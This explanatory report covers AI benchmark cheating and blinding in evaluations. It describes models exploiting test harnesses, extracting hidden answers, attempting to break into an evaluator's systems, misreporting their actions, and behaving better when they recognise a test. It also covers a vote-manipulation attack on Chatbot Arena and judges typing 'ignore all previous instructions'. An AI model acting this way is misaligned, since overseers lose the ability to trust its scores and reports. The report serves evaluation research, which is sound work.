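In June 2026, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, got three very different results from the same set of runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. It defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

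### One set of runs, three estimates

METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. To estimate the horizon, testers give the model tasks of many lengths, fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and read off where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model had cheated:

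| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the suspect runs gives an interval from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR explains that the interval is this wide because discarding those runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

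A made-up example shows how much the treatment of cheating runs can matter. Suppose a model tries ten 1-hour tasks, ten 8-hour tasks and ten 32-hour tasks. It honestly solves nine of the 1-hour tasks and six of the 8-hour tasks, and cheats on all the 32-hour ones. If the tester drops the 32-hour tasks, every remaining success rate is above 50%, so the tester has to guess the task length at which the rate would fall to 50%. Fitting the usual S-shaped curve gives about 13 hours. With seven successes on the 8-hour tasks instead of six, the estimate would be 30 hours, and with eight it would be 280. If the tester instead counts the cheating runs as failures, the estimate stays between 7 and 10 hours in all three cases.

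The low figure may still be wrong despite that stability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, as Anthropic's agents were on 8 of the 11 BrowseComp problems. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is suitable for claims about what a model has shown it can do within the rules. But someone who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous needs an upper bound on its ability, and this method gives something closer to a lower bound.

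Counting runs with cheating as successes makes sense only if the person relying on the score would accept work done that way, and few would accept a model extracting a hidden answer. Discarding those runs is reasonable when cheating is unrelated to task difficulty and plenty of runs without cheating remain at every task length. METR's data failed at least the second condition. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

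METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Cheating could have inflated those scores too, but that would have made the model look stronger, so it doesn't undermine METR's conclusion. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

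### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 67%

Estimates of how often models cheat differ widely, even on the same benchmark. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string of text called the flag. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at CAISI, NIST's AI center, and found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges at Dreadnode, an AI security company, and found cheating in 37.1% of passes.

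CAISI's percentage is a share of all logs, including failures, while Dreadnode's is a share of passes only. In Dreadnode's data, models passed 210 of 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes showed signs of cheating. Those 78 are 15.4% of all attempts, still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

The rest of the difference probably has several causes. Dreadnode gave its agents a web search tool and, in the runs that produced the 37.1% figure, didn't tell them not to use it to find solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. They also judged searches by intent, so searching for the name of a challenge's competition could count as cheating even if the search found nothing useful. CAISI counted only solutions that succeeded because of cheating, and labeled its figure a lower bound.

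An earlier audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues falls in between. It found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

Shao and colleagues audited 15 benchmarks with the same method and found shortcut rates from 0% to 67.0%. The highest rate, for Frontier Science, is a share of passing runs only; as a share of all attempts, it would be 34%. For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified at 21.7%, the auditors examined only runs already flagged as suspicious, so those rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole. Excluding these five, Frontier Science and AutoLab, the overall rate was 1.5%.

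The audit found no cases in five sets of tasks. Four of these were internal test suites, and answers to unpublished tasks are harder to find online. The audit can also miss copied solutions, as it did on Frontier Science, so it may have missed a few cases in these five sets.

How often models exploit the scoring can depend more on the tasks than on the model. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 METR finding that leading models did so in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite, but in over 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. A single cheating rate for "current models" would therefore mean little without the name of the test.

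Even when models rarely take shortcuts, the shortcuts can greatly inflate individual scores. Shao and colleagues report score inflation gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 in five cases. Two of these cases came from the makers of EdgeBench, who had recorded gaps of 0.835 for a leak through the feedback to agents and 0.859 for a grading fault. The five cases were chosen because something had gone badly wrong, so they don't show how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

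### Do models admit to cheating?

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five models the same hacking tests and looked for attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. An AI monitor read each run, and the researchers checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. They treat the cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

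All five models attempted to cheat in some runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear trend with ability and thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal.

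Even the ranking of models by cheating rate may differ between tests. In Dreadnode's runs without instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on 10 of 23 challenges and GPT-5.5 on 5, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 had the slightly higher rate.

These attempts don't mean AISI's published scores are inflated. Its staff read the transcripts of every capability evaluation it publishes, and say that to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated without getting caught. But the attempts can do other harm. When one test was accidentally impossible to solve, the model kept looking for a way around it and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

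AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently report their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some described the action accurately but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. News coverage reported that most models wouldn't admit wrongdoing, which goes further than AISI does. An accurate description helps someone checking a score even when the model defends the action, so a missing description is the bigger problem. AISI concludes that asking models isn't a reliable way to detect cheating.

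Reading the models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable way to detect shortcuts either, because the models often didn't mention them. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before actions that counted as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

### What happens when testers forbid it

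The simplest response is to tell the model not to cheat, and it works surprisingly well. Kouremetis and colleagues ran every model on every challenge under three conditions. The first had no instruction about cheating. The second added a standard instruction to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution online. The third used a severe instruction that listed the forbidden actions and warned that the test was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure.

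| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Passes without signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The last column shows what the researchers call the solve rate. In the runs without an instruction, it is 15 percentage points below the pass rate, and they attribute that entire gap to cheating. By the same reasoning, they say cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean.

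But the other two rows suggest that the true inflation was much smaller. Under the standard instruction, GPT-5.4 passed 11 challenges, 9 of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20. Both models could evidently solve most of these challenges without a shortcut, so counting their cheated passes as failures understated their ability, and may have understated GPT-5.6 Sol's too. A fairer estimate compares the 41.5% pass rate without instructions to the 34–36% of challenges that models solved cleanly when told not to cheat, which puts the average inflation at roughly 5 to 7 points.

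This estimate assumes that the instructions changed only whether models cheated. The severe instruction may also have made some models too cautious, since Claude Opus 4.8's passes dropped from 20 to 14. Because the challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, models may also have remembered some published solutions from training. Auditing their actions would not reveal this.

In *Every Model Cheats*, a blog post summarizing the study, Kouremetis (2026) said that the instructions had backfired on four models, making them cheat more. The full paper treats the increases as noise. Each model tried each challenge only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four challenges out of 23. Most of the increases were smaller than that. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, went from one cheated pass to two.

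Gemini 3 Flash is the hardest case to dismiss. It attempted to cheat on 7 challenges without an instruction, 16 under the standard instruction and none under the severe one. Its sessions in the standard condition were unusually long. The researchers made many comparisons, which makes a large jump more likely to appear by chance, and the increase wasn't statistically significant once they corrected for this. Repeating the runs would show whether the increase was real.

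The instructions mostly stopped web searches for solutions, which fell from 161 runs to 25 between the first and last conditions. Attempts to get the answer from the test's own systems, for example by searching for flag files, rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't done this without instructions did so under the severe instruction. The warning may have led some models to try another shortcut, but the numbers are small, and with one run per challenge the increase could also be due to chance.

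The severe condition also provides the study's best evidence that models disobey. A model that looked up a solution without any instruction against it broke no stated rule, although its pass was still poor evidence of hacking ability. The severe instruction explicitly prohibited such searches, and 8 of the 22 models still produced at least one cheated pass under it. In seven cases under this instruction, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

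The effect of telling models not to cheat varies between tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can't be passed without breaking the specification, where stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%. They also cite work on CTFusion, a test of live hacking challenges, in which passes on an existing benchmark fell by 29% after a no-cheating instruction was added. At Dreadnode, passes were 12% lower with the severe instruction than with none.

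Testers can also lock down the environment, which reduced exploits by 87.7% in another benchmark that the paper cites. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, but a model that ignores it can still get the answer.

### Do newer models cheat less?

The latest models from some developers have very low cheating rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which a model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds figures for several other models:

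| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's two Gemini 4 models took shortcuts far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's two newest models took them least often of all. This fits the idea that developers have learned to train the habit out. But the developer seems to matter at least as much as the release date. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest.

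The 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI cut cheating by nine tenths. Gray Swan also counts some behavior that has little to do with test scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared folder and deleted a large file that another team was using.

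A low rate could also mean that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. In November 2026, a researcher who posts as peralice tested this possibility in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a honeypot, a test environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

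The evidence is thin. It comes from one environment, chosen because Fable 5.2 cheats there, and one added sentence, chosen because it had been the most telling in earlier experiments. peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it "very tentative". The post's title originally called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a comment from another user, Tim Hua, made that description seem less certain.

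Besides identifying a test, the sentence may have acted much like a request to behave well, because it mentioned that someone was measuring the model's behavior. Dreadnode's instructions had a similar effect on models that nobody suspects of unusual awareness. A useful control would be a sentence that mentions a benchmark but not behavior.

Other results in the same post suggest that Fable 5.2 cheats less in some ways but not others. On a benchmark that the author's group is developing, it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan gives the two models identical rates. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In the runs that the grader flagged there, the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had described, enough to change what the solution did. These runs had first looked like false alarms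 because the model's account of its work seemed honest. The model also exploited weaknesses in a programming task that wasn't a honeypot. The author's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's own testing suggests that models are recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, they found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't say how the choices changed, so the 43% can't be used to correct a cheating rate.

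Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't train on them, but a model may still recognize an unfamiliar scenario as a test. To find out how much that affects these rates, testers would have to compare them with the same models' behavior in ordinary use.

METR found the open misbehavior of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. The very low rates that followed within six months could reflect either real improvement or a learned ability to avoid detection.

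For someone who only wants a valid score, though, a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test isn't much of a problem. If it doesn't take the shortcut, its score reflects its own work. But its cheating rate on the test will understate how often it cheats when it doesn't think it's being tested.

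## How do blind judges find out who is answering?

Some tests work only if the judge doesn't know who is answering. On websites that rank chatbots by votes, visitors should pick the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which. In a Turing test, the judge tries to identify the machine, but should do so only from the conversation, without hearing or seeing who is answering. In either case, the judge can instead rely on a cue that the organizers overlooked.

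### Turing's precautions

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a party game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

Turing wanted typed answers, ideally sent by teleprinter, "in order that tones of voice may not help the interrogator". The interrogator also couldn't see or touch the witnesses. Turing set these limits to separate physical abilities from intellectual ones, so that a machine wouldn't lose for lack of a human voice or skin.

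Turing even considered telepathy, for which he thought the statistical evidence was overwhelming. Suppose the interrogator holds up 400 playing cards and asks for the suit of each. A machine can only guess, and might get 104 right. A telepathic man might get 130, which would reveal that he is the human. Turing compared this to a competitor listening "with his ear to the wall", and proposed keeping the same questions but putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room". Few people worry about telepathy today, but the same reasoning applies to any leak that lets the interrogator identify the human without relying on the conversation.

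Typed answers hide a witness's voice but not its speed or accuracy. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then gives an answer that is 100 too low. Elsewhere, Turing writes that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away. He left the machine to fake human speed and accuracy. Anyone who runs the test must either hide each such cue or make the machine imitate it.

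### What went wrong in practice

In November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first contest for the Loebner Prize, billed as the first real Turing test. Shieber, who was a referee, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organizers knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile".

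Those rules protected the programs from the questions most likely to expose them. The winner, Joseph Weintraub, entered his program under the topic "whimsical conversation", so that even its nonsense was on topic. Five of the ten judges took it for a person. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole, but concluded that the contest rewarded tricks such as random typing errors. Weintraub won again in 1992, when the organizers kept the topic limits and, according to Education Week (1993), referees walked around the room monitoring the discussions.

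Three judges classified Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, as a computer, at least one of them because the judge thought no human would know so much about him. Equipment failures had cut the number of humans from four to two, and the judges had been told to expect at least two. A judge who followed that instruction and mistook a person for a program therefore also had to mistake a program for a person. Shieber and the contest's organizer, Robert Epstein, agree that this could have forced one or two of the eight times a judge mistook a program for a person.

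Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor tried to write stricter rules for a bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each chat by text with one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The judges must not know these people personally or by reputation, so they can't recognize a friend's way of writing, and a friend can't easily signal to them. They can discuss any topic. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. The rules don't set a delay for replies, but they leave the details to a committee whose main task is to prevent cheating.

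A program can also leave a judge unsure by staying silent. This came to light by accident when some programs in a series of Turing tests in Britain broke down and stopped replying. *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game* (Warwick and Shah, 2017) reproduces the transcripts, and in every case the judge couldn't say for certain which witness was the machine. According to Cosmos' *Computers 'cheat' the Turing test by staying silent*, there were four such cases, and a program passed if at least three judges in ten labeled it "human" or "unsure". In *Robots Could Hack Turing Test by Keeping Silent*, a Live Science article that appeared in Scientific American, Warwick said that even a rock could pass by this measure.

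The scoring was at fault because it counted a judge's doubt as the machine's success. This resembles the error in the harness that gave full marks to an empty book summary. We also can't tell from four breakdowns how judges would treat silence if warned about it. A simple fix is to discard any conversation in which a witness never replies.

### Two-party and three-party tests

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) controlled timing much more carefully. They recruited 500 people online. Each interrogator had a five-minute text conversation with one witness: a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play a casual young person who made spelling mistakes and wasn't good at math.

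The software delayed each machine reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character in the reply, 0.03 seconds per character in the message it answered, and a random thinking time. A 20-character reply to a 40-character question would take about 8.2 seconds before the thinking time. A "typing" animation started after two to five seconds, whether or not a human witness had begun to type. Interrogators assigned to a machine waited as long for their game to start as recent interrogators had waited for a human partner. Nobody could paste text, and the researchers excluded people who ended the game before the witness had sent a message.

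These are the main differences between the protocols:

| Protocol | Reply delay | Topics | What the human witness should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Left to the machine | Any | Help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth |
| Loebner contest, 1991 | No rule reported | One per witness | Converse naturally on that topic |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager, 2002 | Left to a committee | Any | Seem as human as possible, with invented histories allowed |
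| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Based on message length | Any | Convince the interrogator that they are human |

The last column matters because a human witness who sulks or jokes can make the machine look better. Hill argues in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* that if the human's instructions vary from one test to the next, nobody is conducting a proper test. That goes a little too far, since each experiment can still be sound by itself, but the differing instructions are a good reason not to compare pass rates directly across experiments.

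Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%. Since 54% isn't significantly different from 50%, Jones and Bergen concluded that people couldn't tell whether GPT-4 was human. But interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. They leaned towards answering "human", more strongly when it was true, so they could tell the difference to some extent and the paper's title overstates the result.

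A three-party test avoids this problem because the interrogator talks to a person and a machine side by side and has to choose between them. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with 284 students and online workers, and later 396 longer games. They again delayed the machines' messages according to length. Some models received only basic instructions and background information, while others were also told to play a persona, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The win rate is how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

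| Machine witness | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

In Jones and Bergen's test, a model passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50% and interrogators in the same experiment can tell that ELIZA is a machine. All three models with personas passed.

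The persona raises the question of whether the test measured the model's ability or that of the researchers, who chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behavior into a model. This is a fair defense of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person, but the 36% is better evidence on whether it can work out by itself how to do so.

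### Is a machine that wins too often still indistinguishable?

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects to Jones and Bergen's approach, arguing that a machine should never score above 50% because a perfect imitation would win exactly half the time. By that standard, GPT-4.5's score of 73% is a failure. Reversing every verdict in its games would have identified the human 73% of the time, so the interrogators were evidently responding to a real difference but misreading it.

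Jones and Bergen answer that people differ as well. If two people competed, one might seem more human than the other, and a machine may be good at seeming human in the way that some people are. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they too had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old. The result is strong evidence that the model can pass for a person in a short chat, but it doesn't show that the model's messages are indistinguishable from a person's.

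A later study, *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), found that programs could pick the human more often than the original interrogators had. It used 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The interrogators had been right on 55% of these pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, scored 89% when it saw only the witnesses' messages.

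The persona made the machine harder to identify for language models as well as for people. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% of pairs without the persona to 59% with it, and human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in text, did about equally well either way. But it was right only 59% of the time on ELIZA, which the two language models identified every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects large language models rather than machines in general.

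The detectors' scores may be somewhat too high. The best detectors came out after the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues warn that their training data may have included those models' writing. The transcripts had also been public since April 2025. Still, a smaller program trained on some of the conversations and tested on the rest scored 78%, so the text contains cues that most interrogators miss.

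### What interrogators look for

Interrogators seldom test reasoning. In the 2024 study, 43% of the reasons they gave concerned style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone, and 24% concerned humor, personality and other social qualities. Only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. These shares are rough, since the two people who sorted the reasons agreed on only about half the labels. In the three-party games, style was again the most common reason (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of those games.

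That leaves a lot of room for a persona that changes how a model writes. Shieber complained in 1994 that random typing errors helped programs pass as human, and the 2024 prompt included an instruction to spell badly. Bergen says the models won because they made humanlike mistakes. Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks can't fully explain success in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a person. This doesn't quite follow, because an interrogator who judges mostly by style may choose a machine with the expected style over a person without it.

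Evasion is a separate cue, and judges take it as a sign of a human or a machine depending on what they think machines are like. Verdicts based on how a witness handled questions, such as always replying with another question, were among the most accurate. But some interrogators thought ELIZA was a person because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

In 2024, interrogators who tested reasoning with questions about logic or math were right 78% of the time, but they may simply have been better interrogators. The three-party games give this explanation some support. Students asked more of these questions than online workers and were more accurate, but they were also more accurate with almost every other strategy. Verdicts that picked a witness as human for not knowing something were among the most accurate, so a capable model has to hide what it knows.

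Judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as random letters, or tried commands like "ignore all previous instructions". They rarely did either, so the evidence is limited, but the first strategy is close to what Weintraub suggested in 1991. A contest that bans such moves measures how well a machine copes with a polite stranger, but not how well it withstands someone trying to catch it out.

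Timing still influenced verdicts despite the controls. One interrogator in the 2024 study was certain that GPT-4 was human because it "took a while" to look up Addis Ababa. Another was certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies were slow. A patient interrogator could also exploit the delay formula. It depends on the length of the messages and on chance, so a one-word answer to a hard sum arrives about as fast as a one-word greeting.

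### Recognizing a model in a blind vote

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names, and it ranks the models by combining all the votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone could identify the models before voting and use that knowledge to raise or lower a chosen model's ranking.

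An attacker can simply ask each model who made it, but the site can discard votes from conversations in which a model gives its name. A subtler attacker chooses ordinary prompts in advance, collects many answers to them from the target model and others, and trains a classifier to recognize the target's answers. The attacker then enters the same prompts on the site and votes for the target whenever the classifier detects it. Huang and colleagues identified the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

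An attacker can identify a model from its answers even when its name is hidden, but the 95% doesn't mean that ordinary voters know whose answer they are reading. The attacker picks the prompts and studies the models' answers beforehand, and most voters do neither.

Casting a thousand votes on one model also takes far more than a thousand conversations. If a site has 100 models that appear equally often, each appears in about one pair in 50, so an attacker would need about 50,000 conversations to vote on it a thousand times. Limits on how fast one person can vote are therefore useful. Chatbot Arena already had such limits, along with software to block bots and a system for spotting malicious users. After working with Huang and colleagues, its developers began adding logins and further checks that a visitor is human. These measures make it harder for an attacker to cast many votes, but they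 don't make the answers harder to recognize, and a genuine visitor who knows a favorite model's style can still vote for it.

### Measuring whether the blinding worked

In a blinded drug trial, patients aren't told whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, a look-alike without the active ingredient. Medical researchers have a standard way to check whether patients can tell anyway. They ask each patient to guess, usually with "don't know" as an option, and summarize the guesses in an index.

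Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, calculate one value for each group:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group

It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. James, Bloch and colleagues (1996), in *An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial*, calculate a single value for the whole trial. With two groups, it is:

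James index = [1 + d + (1 − d)k] / 2

Here d is the share of patients who answer "don't know", and k = (w − e) / e, where w is the share of wrong answers among patients who guessed and e is the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to treatment. The index is 0 when everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 when everyone guesses at random and 1 when everyone says "don't know".

Suppose two trials each give 100 patients a drug and 100 a placebo. In both trials, 60 of the patients on the drug guess "drug", 20 guess "placebo" and 20 don't know. Only the placebo groups differ:

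| | Placebo group's guesses (drug / placebo / don't know) | Bang index, drug group | Bang index, placebo group | James index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 60 / 20 / 20 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Trial B | 20 / 60 / 20 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.40 |

In trial A, three quarters of the guesses in each group are "drug", so three quarters are right in the drug group and one quarter in the placebo group. Most patients are just optimistic, so this difference is not evidence that those on the drug know what they are taking. In trial B, patients in both groups can often tell what they are taking. The James index is above 0.5 in trial A because it counts "don't know" as a sign of successful blinding.

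These indices were made for patients but can also be calculated for judges. In the 2024 Turing test, the Bang index is +0.34 for human witnesses and −0.08 for GPT-4. If the interrogators' guesses had contained no information, the two values would add up to zero, as they do in trial A. They add up to +0.26, which again shows that interrogators could partly tell people from GPT-4. For GPT-4.5 in the three-party games, the index is −0.46 because interrogators were usually wrong.

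A patient whose symptoms disappear may reasonably guess that the pills are real, so correct guesses can come from the drug's benefit rather than from a flaw in the blinding. David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, made this argument in 2007 against testing whether blinding had worked at the end of a trial. CONSORT, the main guidelines for reporting trials, had dropped its item on the success of blinding by 2010, partly because of doubts about what such tests measure. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking patients to guess early, before the drug has had time to work, and by asking why they guessed as they did.

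Blind votes on chatbots face the same objection, and asking early doesn't help, because voters see an answer's style and quality in the same text. A voter who guesses that the leading model wrote an answer may have recognized its style or may just have found the answer excellent. A tester could use questions with a checkable answer and ask voters to identify the models only when both answers are correct. If voters still guessed better than chance, they would have to be relying on something other than correctness. To learn whether recognition also changes votes, the tester could have both answers rewritten in one plain style and see whether the preferences hold, although a change could also mean that some voters simply preferred the original style.

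Judges in a Turing test are supposed to guess correctly, so no index can separate skilled judging from a leak. Organizers could test for a leak by replaying the same witness's messages to different judges with short and long delays, much as Pfungst varied what the horse could see. If the verdicts change with the delay, the judges are using response time as a cue.

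## What does the theory of the secret ballot add?

Typed messages and artificial delays stop a witness in a Turing test from accidentally revealing its identity, but they don't help when the witness wants the judge to know it. Designers of voting systems have studied a similar problem for decades, because voters may want to reveal their votes to sell them. They have found that preventing voters from proving how they voted is harder than keeping their votes secret.

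### Three levels of secrecy

The weakest level is ballot privacy. An election has it if an observer can't distinguish the case where Alice votes yes and Bob votes no from the case where their votes are swapped. Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues (2015), in *SoK*, a survey of such definitions, trace this one to Benaloh and Yung (1986). Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2009) used the same swap in their work on formally verifying voting systems.

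The swap can miss a leak when different votes produce the same result. Bernhard and colleagues imagine an election with one candidate, whom each voter scores 0, 1 or 2. Scores of 0 and 2 have the same total as two scores of 1, but no swap turns one pair into the other. A system could therefore reveal which pair the voters had cast and still meet the definition. In the survey's own definition, the observer sees the true result and either the real encrypted ballots or fake ones. If the observer can't tell whether the ballots are real, the real ballots reveal nothing beyond the result.

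The second level, receipt-freeness, means that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. In a voting booth, a voter can take a bribe and then vote for someone else, so a buyer has little reason to pay. Benaloh and Tuinstra (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that earlier electronic systems with a publicly verifiable count had lost this "plausible deniability", because voters could leave with a receipt, or evidence that proves their vote to someone else. In some systems, a buyer can give the voter a ready-made encrypted ballot and check that it appears on the public list. Other researchers later showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's full system also allowed receipts, but the definition remained in use.

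Coercion resistance is an even stronger requirement than receipt-freeness. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes three attacks that receipt-freeness doesn't prevent. An attacker can order a voter to stay away, to vote at random, or to hand over the secret key that authorizes a ballot. A system resists coercion if the attacker can't tell whether the voter obeyed. In the paper's design, the voter gives the attacker a fake key that looks real and votes with the real one. Officials discard ballots cast with fake keys without revealing whose they were. The counting work grows with the square of the number of voters, so the design is practical only for small elections.

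### What leaks despite encryption

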